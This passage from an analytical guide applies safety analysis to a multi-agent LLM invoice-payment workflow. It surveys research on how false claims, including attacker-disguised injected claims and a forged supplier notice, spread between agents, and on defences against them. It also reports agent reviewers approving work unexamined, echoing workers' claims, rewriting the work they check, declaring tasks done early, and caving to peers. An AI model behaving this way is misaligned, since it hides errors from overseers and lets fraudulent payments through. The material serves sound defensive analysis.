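| sᵢ(t) | The probability that agent *i* has adopted the claim at round *t* |
| aᵢⱼ | 1 if agent *i* reads the output of agent *j*, otherwise 0; the matrix A holds all these values |
| β | The probability that an agent adopts the claim in one round from one source that has adopted it |
| δ | The probability that an agent drops the claim in one round, through forgetting, self-correction or an outside check |

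Agent *j* passes the claim to agent *i* with probability β aᵢⱼ sⱼ(t), because agent *i* has to read agent *j*, agent *j* has to have adopted the claim, and agent *i* has to accept it. The probability that agent *j* does not pass it on is one minus that. Xie and colleagues assume that the sources act independently within a round. The probability that every source fails is then the product of the separate probabilities, and the probability that at least one succeeds is:

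> fᵢ(t) = 1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − β aᵢⱼ sⱼ(t))

With β = 0.3 and two sources that have both adopted the claim, this gives 1 − 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.51.

In the next round, an agent holds the claim either because it held it before and did not drop it, or because it has just adopted it:

> sᵢ(t+1) = (1 − δ) sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) fᵢ(t)

Early on, few agents are likely to hold the claim, so every s is small. The factor 1 − sᵢ(t) is then close to 1, and fᵢ(t) is close to the plain sum β Σⱼ aᵢⱼ sⱼ(t). This turns the equation into a matrix multiplication, in which I is the identity matrix:

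> s(t+1) ≈ [(1 − δ) I + βA] s(t)

With repeated multiplication, the result eventually grows or shrinks by a constant factor at each step, 1 − δ + βρ(A). The spectral radius ρ(A) is the size of the largest eigenvalue of A. It measures how strongly the pattern of who reads whom returns a claim to agents that have already passed it on. The claim spreads at first if the factor is above 1, or equivalently if βρ(A)/δ is above 1.

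For simple layouts, an analyst can find ρ by hand. Suppose a hub exchanges messages with four workers, and the analyst gives the hub a weight of 2 and each worker a weight of 1. The analyst then replaces each agent's weight with the total weight of the agents it reads. The hub gets 4 and each worker gets 2. Every weight has doubled, so ρ is 2. If five agents all read each other and each starts with 1, each gets 4, so ρ is 4. The table uses invented values of β = 0.3 and δ = 0.2.

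| Layout | ρ(A) | Ratio βρ(A)/δ | Growth factor per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hub and four workers | 2 | 3 | 1.4 |
| Five agents that all read each other | 4 | 6 | 2.0 |
| A one-way chain of five agents | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |

The invoice workflow has the first layout, with the orchestrator as the hub and the three workers and the reviewer agent around it. To bring its ratio below 1, the company would have to cut β from 0.3 to under 0.1 or raise δ from 0.2 to over 0.6.

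The spread also depends on where the claim starts. Under the full equation, an average of 47% of the five agents hold the claim after two rounds if the orchestrator adopts it first, compared with 27% if a worker does.

### Why a chain can score zero and still fail

An error can do harm by travelling down a one-way chain just once, even though by the criterion every error in such a chain dies out. No claim returns to an agent that has passed it on, so ρ is zero. With β = 0.9, a claim gets through all four handoffs of a five-agent chain on the first attempt 66% of the time.

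In the fraud, the false number reached the payment worker by a route of this kind, through the shared supplier records. The arrow through those records raises ρ only from 2 to about 2.1, so an analyst who used the ratio to decide which arrows mattered would probably have ignored it.

The criterion is therefore useful for layouts with loops, where agents keep reading each other's work. For a one-way route, the analyst should trace the route through the control structure and estimate the chance that the error gets through each handoff, given what came through the one before.

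### What the experiments found

To fit the equations, Xie and colleagues gave one agent in a group of five a random code word. They counted another agent as having adopted it if its output contained the exact code word. They ran 20 five-round trials of each layout.

| Layout | Fitted β | Fitted δ | Agents with the code word at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hub and four workers | 0.67 | 0.000 | 100% |
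| A one-way chain | 0.92 | 0.005 | 92% |
| A chain with some links back | 0.85 | 0.020 | 82% |
| All agents read each other | 0.37 | 0.025 | 98% |

The chain reached 92% although its ρ is zero. The table also shows that β varies with the layout, so an analyst cannot measure it in one layout and use it in another. With the same β, five agents that all read each other would have twice the ratio of a hub with four workers, but the fitted values of βρ(A) are much closer, at 1.48 and 1.34 respectively. The ratio is of little use here because δ is so close to zero. Xie and colleagues use the difference βρ(A) − δ instead.

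The fitted curves follow the data closely, but this is weak evidence for the model because each fit adjusts two parameters to match four data points. Repeating a code word is also easier to detect than relying on a false belief.

Xie and colleagues then tested six frameworks with teams of three or four agents. LangChain and MetaGPT ran as chains, LangGraph and CrewAI had a hub, and in AutoGen and CAMEL the agents shared one conversation. The researchers put a plausible but outdated notice about a data source into one agent's instructions. When that was the first agent, the error reached every agent in five of the frameworks and an average of 89% of agents in LangChain. The teams' reviewers did not reliably stop the error.

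In CrewAI and LangGraph, the two frameworks with a hub, an error that started at the hub reached every agent. An error that started with a worker reached 16% of agents in CrewAI and 10% in LangGraph. For the invoice workflow, this is a reason to check what the orchestrator sends out before adding more checks on individual workers.

The later an error was corrected, the more work there was to undo. An intervention at step 2 came after an average of 1.0 round of contaminated work, and one at step 6 came after an average of 3.9 rounds. This increase is partly true by definition, because more rounds have passed by step 6, and it is not evidence that the agents had become harder to persuade.

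The team also inserted false claims as an attacker might. Bare claims seldom affected the final result, but claims disguised to look legitimate usually did. A β measured on accidental errors is therefore a poor guide to how forged notices spread, because an attacker can choose wording that agents accept. Xie and colleagues do not name the language model that ran the agents, so it is hard to judge how the rates would change with a stronger one.

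### Tracking claims between agents

The defence in *From Spark to Fire* is a software layer that intercepts messages between agents. It splits each message into single claims and compares them with a record of claims it has already confirmed. If a claim follows from the record, the layer lets it through. If a claim contradicts the record, the layer returns the message to its sender for correction, along with the evidence. A claim that does neither counts as uncertain.

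The layer has three modes for uncertain claims. The fastest passes them on with a warning label. The balanced mode checks those from influential agents, such as a hub, and the strict mode checks them all. The checks use a knowledge base and GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model.

Xie and colleagues tested the layer on MetaGPT, AutoGen and LangGraph with inserted claims. The table compares the layer with agents that review their own messages and with two existing defences. Of these defences, AGrail checks whole messages and the control-flow guard checks which agent may act next.

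| Defence | Final result free of the false claim | Final result also usable | Tokens per usable clean result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-review | 32% | 32% | 12,749 |
| Claim tracking, fast | 89% | 88% | 21,227 |
| Claim tracking, balanced | 93% | 91% | 30,844 |
| Claim tracking, strict | 94% | 93% | 57,610 |
| AGrail | 79% | 11% | 19,902 |
| Control-flow guard | 76% | 16% | 13,323 |

Some settings did much worse than these averages. In LangGraph, the fast mode kept the result clean in only 58% of runs for one type of disguised claim, and even the strict mode did so in only 77% for another. AGrail and the control-flow guard stopped many false claims, but mostly by stopping the work. A company that measured only the share of clean results could easily miss that the work had stopped.

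The researchers also removed parts of the layer to see which mattered. When the layer could detect false claims but not block or return them, only 3.1% of final results were clean, compared with 2.2% with no defence. The records worker had the same problem with the unconfirmed account.

In LangGraph, the strict mode worked by lowering the fitted β from 0.42 to 0.04, and the share of agents that had adopted the claim by the end fell from 80% to 4%. Xie and colleagues had designed the layer to raise δ as well, but the fitted δ fell from 0.08 to zero. By the model's criterion, the claim could still spread because βρ(A) remained above δ, but it spread too slowly to get far before the run ended. A workflow can therefore exceed the threshold without failing, and the chain was not protected even though its value was below the threshold.

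Claim tracking depends on what counts as confirmed. If the layer treated the supplier records as a trusted source, it would approve the false account number as soon as the records worker stored it.

### Comparing teams with a single agent

Tracing one false claim does not show how often a team gets the whole job wrong. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares a single agent with four kinds of team. In an independent team, agents work alone and an aggregator joins their answers without comparing them. In a decentralised team, agents debate as peers. A centralised team has an orchestrator, and a hybrid team has both an orchestrator and some messages between peers.

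The study covers 260 configurations, each a combination of a model, an architecture and a benchmark. The nine models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the most capable were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The six benchmarks test web research, financial analysis, planning in Minecraft, office tasks, software repair and command-line work. Every architecture used the same prompts and tools, and single agents and teams had equal computing budgets.

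Changes in success rate relative to a single agent ranged from a gain of 80.8% to a loss of 70.0%. The largest gain was in financial analysis, where a centralised team raised success from 35% to 63%. Its agents could research regulation, company filings and operations at the same time. The largest loss was in the Minecraft tasks, where independent agents succeeded 17% of the time and a single agent 57%. A single agent could craft a wall in three turns. A centralised team assigned separate agents to look up the recipe, check the inventory and craft the wall, although only the crafting was necessary. Across all benchmarks and team designs, the average change was −0.3%.

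In the study, teams helped less when a single agent already did well, with a threshold at about 45% success. This result held up best under the study's statistical checks, and it matters for the later decision about whether to use fewer agents.

Kim and colleagues also fitted an equation to predict performance. It identified the best architecture for 87% of held-out configurations. But when they tested three newer models on web research, it wrongly predicted for each one that the hybrid team would be best. The software and command-line benchmarks used only 20 tasks each, so individual results on them are uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way.

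### Errors did not multiply by 17

The best-known figures from the study are error amplification factors of 17.2 for independent agents and 4.4 for centralised teams. Readers can easily take the first figure to mean that independent agents make 17 times as many errors as one agent. In *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, for instance, Banu (2026) describes the factors as ratios of a team's error rate to a single agent's, though he warns against putting them directly into his own formulas.

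Kim and colleagues define two measures. The trace-level factor uses the tokens in execution traces to estimate how much extra work coordination failures cause. The values 17.2 and 4.4 are trace-level factors. The task-level factor is the share of tasks a team fails divided by the share a single agent fails. The table's task-level values follow from the average success rates.

| Architecture | Average success | Task-level error factor | Trace-level factor |
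|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |

Independent agents therefore failed about 18% more tasks than a single agent, while the other teams failed about as many. In this calculation, only the independent agents fall within the task-level range of about 1.1 to 1.3 given by Kim and colleagues, who may have averaged the benchmarks differently. The range is wider on individual benchmarks. Independent agents failed 1.9 times as often as a single agent in Minecraft, and the centralised team failed 0.57 times as often in financial analysis.

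A task-level factor of 17.2 would be impossible here because the single agent failed 53.4% of tasks. Even a team that failed every task would have a factor of only 1.9. Banu's own theorem also limits the factor. If each of *n* agents errs with probability *p* and any error makes the team fail, the team fails with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is at most *n* times *p*. In his example, a team of three agents that each err 10% of the time fails 27.1% of the time, a factor of 2.71. Kim and colleagues used three independent agents, so this kind of accumulation could at most triple the error rate.

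The confusion comes partly from the study's description of the 17.2 as the result of "unchecked error propagation". Independent agents never read each other's work, so they cannot pass errors to one another. The trace-level factor on its own also had no statistically significant link with performance once the regression included the other measures (p = 0.658).

The breakdown by type of error is more useful for finding loss scenarios. Single agents failed to use information established earlier, as with the three lost words, at a rate of 15.8–25.2%, compared with 24.1% for independent agents and 8.3% for centralised teams. So an orchestrator can preserve details that agents would otherwise lose. Coordination failures, such as misread messages and conflicting tasks, occurred at a rate of 1.8% in centralised teams and 12.4% in hybrid ones.

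### Using the figures in an analysis

An estimate used to rank scenarios only has to get their order roughly right. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) predict how errors spread by measuring how each agent responds to errors in its input and combining the responses. Across six workflows and three Qwen models, their predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with the observed results, where 1 means the order matched perfectly. Predicting the results directly by regression gave 0.47. This gives analysts a reason to measure individual agents in the workflow rather than copy β and δ from a published table.

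The company could put a harmless marker in a test notice and use the traces to count how often each agent passes it on. It should also count how often agents remove errors. *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) proposes a factor for a whole chain of agents that is below 1 if factual errors shrink and above 1 if they grow. The analyst can then repeat the ranking with higher and lower values. If a check on the orchestrator's messages ranks first every time, the exact values hardly matter. If the order keeps changing, the values are too uncertain to support a ranking.

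Small samples are a particular problem for rare errors. Twenty test runs without an error are consistent with a true error rate of up to 14%, at the 95% confidence level. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 runs without an error, and changing the model or instructions means starting again.

The analyst should not drop a scenario because its estimated probability is low. Such estimates describe past runs, but a fraudster who finds a wording that works can use it on every invoice. Xie and colleagues similarly caution that their ratio is a heuristic and not a calibrated predictor of risk.

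The share of agents that adopt a claim can also be the wrong measure. If only the payment worker accepts a false account number, the company still loses the money, even though the claim has reached just one of its five agents. For H1, the analyst needs the probability that the payment worker acts on the number before anyone confirms the account.

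## Feedback loops between agents, and whether reviewers correct them

The invoice workflow has one agent, the reviewer, whose only job is to catch other agents' errors, and it approved the fraudulent payment. The reviewer and the orchestrator form a feedback loop in which the orchestrator proposes, the reviewer objects, and the orchestrator revises. Such loops can remove errors, but they can also preserve them or add new ones.

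### What a corrective loop needs

To correct errors, a loop needs a goal, feedback about the real state of the thing it controls, enough time to act, and the power to change the outcome. An aircraft's brake unit has all four when the aircraft lands on a long enough runway. The reviewer agent has a goal, reads the proposal before the money leaves the account, and can send the proposal back. But it lacks feedback about the account's real state, because all its information comes from the proposal, which the orchestrator wrote.

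Suppose the company tells the reviewer to ask whenever it is in doubt. The reviewer asks the orchestrator whether the new account belongs to the supplier. The orchestrator asks the records worker, which replies that the account number matches the one in the supplier's latest notice. The orchestrator passes this on, and the reviewer approves the payment. The trace looks like careful checking, but every answer relies on the forged notice, and nobody has phoned the supplier. More rounds of questions would increase agreement among the agents without adding any evidence that the account is genuine.

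To find loops like this, the analyst traces each item of feedback to its origin. If every item leads back only to text that another agent wrote or forwarded, the loop has no feedback from the outside world, such as a phone call, a bank statement or a signed delivery note.

In software, a test that runs the code does the same job. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, gave ten coding agents, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, chains of 20 requests, each building on the code from the previous one. Hidden tests checked the code after every request, but the agents did not see the results. On average, they completed 51% of the chains. In a second version, a message told the agent when a request had failed, but not why, and allowed one repair. This raised the average to 59%, with gains ranging from 1 to 22 percentage points across models. However, some repairs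 broke working code, and the share of chains in which a previously passing test failed rose by 3 to 9 points.

A reviewer's power to change the final answer matters as much as the information it has. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) describes an experiment by Yang and colleagues that compared a pipeline containing a reviewer with open discussion among peers. The pipeline's reviewer was more precise (0.861 against 0.644), but the pipeline did worse because the reviewer's criticisms were less likely to affect the final answer.

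### A writer and a reviewer that never finish, or always agree

A writer and a reviewer can revise without end if the reviewer's standard is impossible to meet. Suppose the reviewer must return any proposal in which the supplier's name differs from the name on the invoice or in the records. The name is "Northgate Packaging" on the invoice and "Northgate Packaging Ltd" in the records. The orchestrator changes the name to match the invoice, and the reviewer returns the proposal because it no longer matches the records. The orchestrator changes it back, the reviewer returns it again, and this repeats until the invoice is overdue (H3). In the trace, the proposal alternates between two versions, the same objections recur, and no new evidence arrives between rounds.

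Language models often write checks that no work can pass. *VerifierBench* (2026) tests programs that models generate to verify agents' work. Some of these programs rejected every test case, whether correct or not, and accounted for 88% to 96% of all wrong rejections. In one batch, between 68 and 75 of the 222 programs rejected everything. A company can easily detect such a reviewer by giving it a few proposals known to be sound.

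Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake and approve proposals out of habit, without examining them. *TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied teams with a planner, an executor that did the work and a verifier that judged it. The researchers inspected 384 wrong approvals and found three recurring patterns. In "optimistic" verdicts, the verifier approved the work without looking at the executor's evidence. In "echo" verdicts, it repeated the executor's claim that the work was complete. In "verifier-rewrite" failures, it tried to edit the work instead of judging it.

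In the invoice workflow, an echo verdict might read "matched and checked" because the proposal contains those words. The signs are a verdict with no tool call before it, wording copied from the proposal, and a pass rate near 100% that doesn't fall when the proposals get worse.

Whether a verifier rewrites the work it checks depends on its access as well as its instructions. In TeamBench, verifiers tried to edit code 256 times when only their instructions defined their role, and 72 times when the operating system enforced it. If the invoice reviewer's login let it correct an account number, nobody would review the correction.

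### Peers that converge on one another's view

Suppose the company replaces the reviewer with a panel of three agents that read one another's verdicts before a final vote. One of them notices that the bank details changed two days ago and votes to hold the payment. The other two write confidently that the goods and the price agree. In the next round, the dissenter switches sides, and the panel approves the payment unanimously (H1). The trace shows the changed vote, but no agent opened a document, used a tool or answered the objection between the two rounds.

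Reid and colleagues call this conformity bias. Each agreement adds pressure on the remaining agents, so the group can unanimously support a claim that no agent was confident of at first. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (2025) extends the idea to agents that judge a debate, which can also be sycophantic and echo an answer that is polished or confidently worded but wrong.

In the debates that Pitre and colleagues collected, the initial majority was wrong and stayed wrong in 41% of cases, and was wrong but gave way to a correct final answer in 21%. So about one wrong majority in three recovered. Debate turned a correct majority answer into a wrong one in only 4% of cases, so it corrected more majorities than it misled. Correct minorities changed the group's answer in 6% of debates but lost in 14%. The agents also became more confident over the rounds even when they were wrong, so confidence is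 a poor guide to when a debate should stop.

Telling agents to value accuracy may not stop them from abandoning correct answers. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025), a prompt that promised a reward for correct answers did not appear to reduce the number of switches from a correct answer to a wrong one. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) found that agents sharing one model did better when they corrected their own answers in isolation than in unguided debate. It attributes the harm from debate to three separate causes: conformity, sensitivity to the extra text in the input, and failure of the rule that combines several answers into one. The weight of each cause depends on the model.

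An analyst shouldn't count every changed vote as conformity, because an agent may change its answer just by reconsidering it. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) controls for this by having an agent reconsider its answer without seeing its peers' answers. If a panel's dissenter would have changed its vote anyway, hiding the other verdicts from it won't prevent the change.

### Three forecasts by the same model

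*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* keeps the model and its information fixed and varies only how the agents work together. Claude Opus 4.6 forecast 100 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a prediction market, in five arrangements. Agents worked separately and had their answers averaged, worked under an orchestrator, worked in a pipeline, debated for two rounds, or debated for up to three rounds, stopping once their estimates were within five percentage points of each other. All had the same tools, with web search switched off.

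The paper examines the three questions on which the arrangements disagreed most. The answer to each turned out to be yes.

| Arrangement | Oil price reaches $100 low | Actress wins a nomination | Football team beats the spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate agents, averaged | 58% | 83–87% | 50% |
| Orchestrator and specialists | 55% | 83–87% | 50% |
| Pipeline | 85% | 83–87% | 25% |
| Debate | 12% | 83–87% | 50% |
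| Agreement required | 15% | 35% | 50% |
| Market price | 59% | 87% | 50% |

On the oil question, both arrangements in which agents revised after reading their peers ended far on the wrong side. The paper interprets this as the collapse of a correct minority view. On the nomination question, the agents that had to agree started from different estimates and settled on 35%, which the paper calls midpoint anchoring.

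A pipeline has no feedback loop, so a later stage cannot report back that it received nothing useful. In the football forecast, the pipeline moved to 25%, while four other arrangements stayed at 50% for lack of information. According to the paper, the pipeline moved because its last stage had to commit to a forecast once the earlier stages had produced any analysis, however empty.

These cases illustrate mechanisms but cannot show how common those mechanisms are, because they were chosen for the paper for their extreme disagreement. Over all 100 questions, the arrangement that required agreement had the worst score and the pipeline had the best, but paired tests found no significant difference between any two arrangements. No arrangement beat the market, which is unsurprising because the agents could see past prices but could not look up recent news.

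### Retries and re-planning that repeat an action

A retry loop goes wrong when it treats a missing reply as proof that the action failed. Suppose the payment worker releases €6,200 at 16:50, and the connection drops before the bank's confirmation comes back. The orchestrator marks the payment as failed and assigns it again at 17:05. The worker checks the payment history, which is updated only overnight, finds the invoice listed as unpaid and pays it a second time (H2). Unlike the earlier case with two copies of the worker, this one involves a single worker that does everything in order, and the error occurs because the loop retries before the history is updated.

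Re-planning can hide the repetition. If the orchestrator responds to the failure by creating a new proposal with a new number, a search for the old number will not show that both proposals are for the same payment. The analyst should therefore search traces by supplier, invoice and amount, and look for a second release after a timeout or a new plan, with no call in between to read the bank's own record.

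Software that records a default value when a step fails can also produce false feedback. In the forecasting study, technical errors interrupted six of 500 forecasts, and the software entered 50% for each. The main scores excluded these six, but an agent reading the 50% values would have had no reason to doubt them. A payment worker that reports "unpaid" when it cannot reach the bank creates the same problem.

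### An orchestrator that stops too early, or never

An orchestrator needs a rule for deciding when a job is finished. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer* lists common ones: a maximum number of rounds, agreement within some tolerance, and an outside limit such as time or budget. Meeting any of these conditions does not establish that the result is correct.

Early stopping often occurs because the orchestrator counts replies instead of results. Suppose its job is to handle every invoice due on Friday. The matching worker reports a mismatch on one and suggests asking the supplier. Every task now has an answer, so the orchestrator reports that the job is complete. Nobody asks the supplier, and the invoice stays unpaid (H3). In the trace, the orchestrator issues its final report while a question or a promised action is still open.

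The coding agents in BOBA similarly stopped early, declaring a request done once their own tests passed, although those tests barely lowered the chance of a mistake. Cuadron and Gupta found that the next request failed about twice as often when it started from broken code, and that agents eventually repaired only 14% to 33% of the failed tests.

An orchestrator may never stop if its goal depends on something no agent can provide. For instance, if it must get the supplier's confirmation of every delivery date, and the supplier's agent can only answer "your message has been received", the two can exchange messages indefinitely without resolving any open questions. An inactivity timeout will not end the exchange, because each reply counts as activity.

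### How well agent reviewers catch errors

Overall accuracy can make a useless reviewer look good. If 2% of outputs contain an error, a reviewer that accepts everything is right 98% of the time. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) therefore recommends measuring the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer accepts. The analyst also needs the share of correct outputs that the reviewer rejects.

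In TeamBench, verifiers approved 49% of the submissions that failed an automatic grader and rejected fewer than 19% of those that passed. The 49% excludes cases in which the verifier gave no verdict, and counting them as non-approvals lowers the figure to 22%. Among the three models tested as verifiers, the rate of wrong approvals ranged from 36% for GPT-5.4 Mini to 77% for Gemini-3 Flash. These are small models, so the rates may not apply to the strongest ones.

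In a separate test with Gemini-3 Flash in every role, removing the verifier raised the team's average score by 5.5 points. This model was the worst at spotting bad work, so the result is stronger evidence about poor reviewers than about reviewers in general.

The problem persists in newer models, at least for code. Cuadron and Gupta asked models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5, whether finished code was correct, and the models were right 53% of the time.

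*How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) gives a more favourable result. A final verifier checked 229 retail tasks, of which agents had completed 92 correctly. It rejected 61% of the invalid results and 17% of the correct ones. For the same runs, this reduced the share of all tasks ending with a false claim of success from 57% to 21%. In a small pilot with airline tasks, the verifier again caught 61% of the invalid results, but it also rejected 7 of the 17 correct ones.

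Agents completed nearly the same share of retail tasks correctly with the verifier (40%) as in a minimal setup without it (38%). The verifier stopped bad results from going out but did little to produce good ones. For H1, the company needs bad results to be stopped, since a stopped payment can still go out later.

Changing the reviewer's model may only replace one kind of error with another. In *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (2026), when one verifier ran on GPT-5.4, it wrongly accepted about 27 fewer items per pass but wrongly rejected about 238 more.

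### Reviewers that make the workers' mistakes

Agents can agree on an error without reading one another's work when they run on the same or similar models and fail on the same inputs. Reid and colleagues call this monoculture collapse and distinguish it from conformity, which arises through interaction. Hiding panel members' verdicts from one another would reduce conformity but would not affect monoculture collapse.

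Using models from different companies reduces shared errors but does not eliminate them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. Shared errors weaken review because a judge that would have given the same wrong answer marks it as correct.

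Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimate how much a panel's agreement is worth. If *n* judges have an average correlation ρ between their errors, the panel carries about as much information as this number of independent judges:

> n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The study's main panel had ten judges, built from five open-weight models with two prompts each. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.21, which made the panel equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Three stronger judges, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were right 91% to 93% of the time on one dataset, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges.

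Adding five open-weight judges to six frontier ones doubled the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. On the same dataset, however, the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the vote of the three strongest judges. Adding more independent judges helps only if they are also accurate enough. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors between language models and another kind of judging model, so using a different design doesn't guarantee independence.

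The reviewer's model made little difference in the fraud, because any reviewer that read only the proposal would have seen a matched invoice and an account number that agreed with the records. Reviewers can miss the same problem because they use the same model or because they see the same information, and only the second cause appears in the control structure.

### A reviewer over 20 handoffs

If a workflow has 20 handoffs and each is correct 98% of the time, 67% of runs (0.98²⁰) have no errors. Suppose a reviewer reads every handoff and the sender fixes the errors it catches. If the reviewer catches 80% of errors, the error rate per handoff falls from 2% to 0.4%, and 92% of runs (0.996²⁰) have no errors. If the reviewer misses the same kinds of errors as the senders and catches only 30%, the rate falls to 1.4%, and 75% of runs (0.986²⁰) have no errors.

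| Reviewers | Errors left per handoff | Correct runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 67% |
| One that catches 30% | 1.4% | 75% |
| One that catches 80% | 0.4% | 92% |
| Two that each catch 80%, with shared errors | 0.28% | 95% |
| Two that each catch 80%, independently | 0.08% | 98% |

In the row with shared errors, the second reviewer catches only 30% of what the first one missed.

The table does not account for reviewers rejecting correct work. If the reviewer that catches 80% of errors also returned 17% of correct handoffs, as the retail verifier did with correct tasks, a run would contain about three needless returns. Suppose one in 20 of these returns led the sender to replace correct work with incorrect work, and nobody checked the revision. The share of correct runs would then fall from 92% to 78%. At one in ten, it would fall to 66%, slightly below the share with no reviewer.

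How often this damage occurs depends on the agent doing the revising. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting* tested one capable agent on 100 olympiad mathematics problems with different reviewers. The agent's own model detected more errors than any other reviewer, but it also rejected 35% of the correct answers and did not significantly improve accuracy. Few correct answers were changed to wrong ones, because the agent tended to keep its answer. The rate of damage can therefore be low even when the reviewer is bad.

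### When an agent reviewer is worth having

The case for agent reviewers is that they can read every proposal within seconds, which a finance officer cannot, and that even a mediocre one stops some losses. They can also be as reliable as people when they have enough information. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a test on 55 development tasks in which an agent that inspected the intermediate work matched the human baseline for reliability.

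Reviewers take time, reject sound work and accept much that is wrong. They may also weaken other checks. The records worker's designers left out an account check because a later agent was responsible for it, and any designer could leave out a check for the same reason if a reviewer will see the work later.

Which case is stronger depends on the conditions.

| Condition | A reviewer is likely to help | A reviewer is likely to add little or do harm |
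|---|---|---|
| Evidence | It reads something the writer did not produce, such as a call log | It reads only the writer's account |
| Errors | Measurements show that it catches the workers' own errors | It misses what the workers miss |
| Difficulty | A single agent often fails at the task | A single agent already does well |
| Power | Its verdict stops the payment | Its verdict goes into a log |
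| Revision | A wrong return causes a short delay | A wrong return leads to changes nobody checks |

The row on difficulty is based on TeamBench, in which Kim and colleagues compared full teams with single agents. Teams scored 15.7 points higher on the fifth of tasks that single agents found hardest, and 7 to 10 points lower on the easiest three fifths. The comparison covers the whole team, so the verifier accounts for only part of these differences.

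A company can also choose which error it prefers its reviewer to make. Wrongly approving a payment to a new account may lose the whole sum, while wrongly holding it leads to a phone call and perhaps a late fee. A strict reviewer therefore suits payments to accounts that have recently changed. If the company confirmed a supplier's account years ago, the same strictness would mostly make legitimate payments late.

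## Deciding who is responsible for each constraint

For H1, the safety constraint is that the company must not pay an unverified account. In the fraud, several agents had something to do with that constraint and none of them kept it, so the analyst has to write down who is responsible for each one. "Responsible" can refer to any of three questions, which people often merge:

- Which controller must act to keep the constraint?
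- Which person answers for that controller?
- Who is liable in law if nobody keeps it?

The payment worker was the controller for the €8,400 payment, because it was the last agent that could have held the payment. The company's accounts manager might be the person who answers for it, and would have to explain the loss to the directors and get the instructions changed. The legal consequences fall on the company, which probably still owes the supplier €8,400, unless a contract or a court puts part of the loss on the supplier, whose agent forwarded the forged notice.

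An agent can be the controller, because a controller needs only a control action, the right information and enough time. It cannot answer for the result as a manager does. It can generate an explanation, but it has no job to lose and does not control its own instructions, and the company may replace its language model. It also cannot be liable, because it owns nothing from which to pay damages and no major legal system recognises an AI system as a legal person.

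Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger, contrary to the airline's rules, that it was possible to travel first and apply for the reduced fare later. *The Ineliminable Anchor* recounts that the airline argued the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, and that a tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument in 2024. The tribunal handles small claims and its decisions do not bind other courts, but a company that tried the same defence for a payment agent would have little reason to expect it to succeed.

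Treating which controller enforces a constraint and which person is accountable for it as one question leaves gaps. If a company makes the payment worker "responsible for accounts", nobody has to notice when the worker's instructions are wrong. If the company writes "the finance director is responsible" instead, no controller is assigned to hold a payment before it goes out.

### Building the responsibility table

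The analyst gives each constraint a row and fills in the columns in this order:

1. Controller: the agent, person or ordinary program whose action can keep the constraint.
2. Authority: the action it can take, according to its login and the code as well as its instructions.
3. Information: what would tell it that it has to act. Traces are better evidence for this than design documents.
4. Time: how long it has between receiving that information and the last moment at which acting helps.
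5. Human owner: a person or a post, with the power to stop the controller and get its instructions changed.

It helps to ask the people in the table separately, because they know different parts of the system. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) ran an STPA of a tool that a Dutch municipality uses to assess welfare claims. They gave municipal staff, ombudsman staff and civil society organisations the same draft diagram to correct. The municipal staff added the politicians who commission and approve the tool. The civil society staff added routes for complaints and asked which body the outside developer answered to.

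Here are four rows for the invoice workflow as it stood before any repairs. The managers are additions to the example.

| Constraint | Controller | Authority | Information | Time | Human owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No payment of €10,000 or more goes to an unverified account (H1) | Reviewer agent and finance officer | The reviewer can return a proposal, and the officer can refuse it | The proposal; the officer also sees the reviewer's pass | Seconds for the reviewer, two minutes for the officer | IT manager for the reviewer; the officer for the approval |
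| The company pays each invoice only once (H2) | Payment worker | Can stop a payment | The payment history, updated overnight | A retry can come after 15 minutes | Accounts manager, who can suspend the worker |
| Somebody settles each mismatch before the invoice falls due (H3) | Nobody | None | The matching worker's report, which goes to the orchestrator | Days | Nobody |
| Supplier data goes only to people entitled to it (H4) | Orchestrator | Can send or withhold an email | The address, but no list of who is entitled to what | Seconds | Privacy manager, who cannot stop an email or change the instructions |

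The two controllers in the row for large payments can each leave a check to the other, so the row is less safe than it looks. Suppose a proposal for €14,000 arrives with a new account number. The reviewer's instructions mention that a person checks every proposal of this size, so the reviewer compares only the goods and the price and passes the proposal. The finance officer's guidance describes the proposals as already reviewed, so the officer looks only at the amount and the supplier's name and approves. Neither has checked the account number or has any information about whether somebody phoned the supplier.

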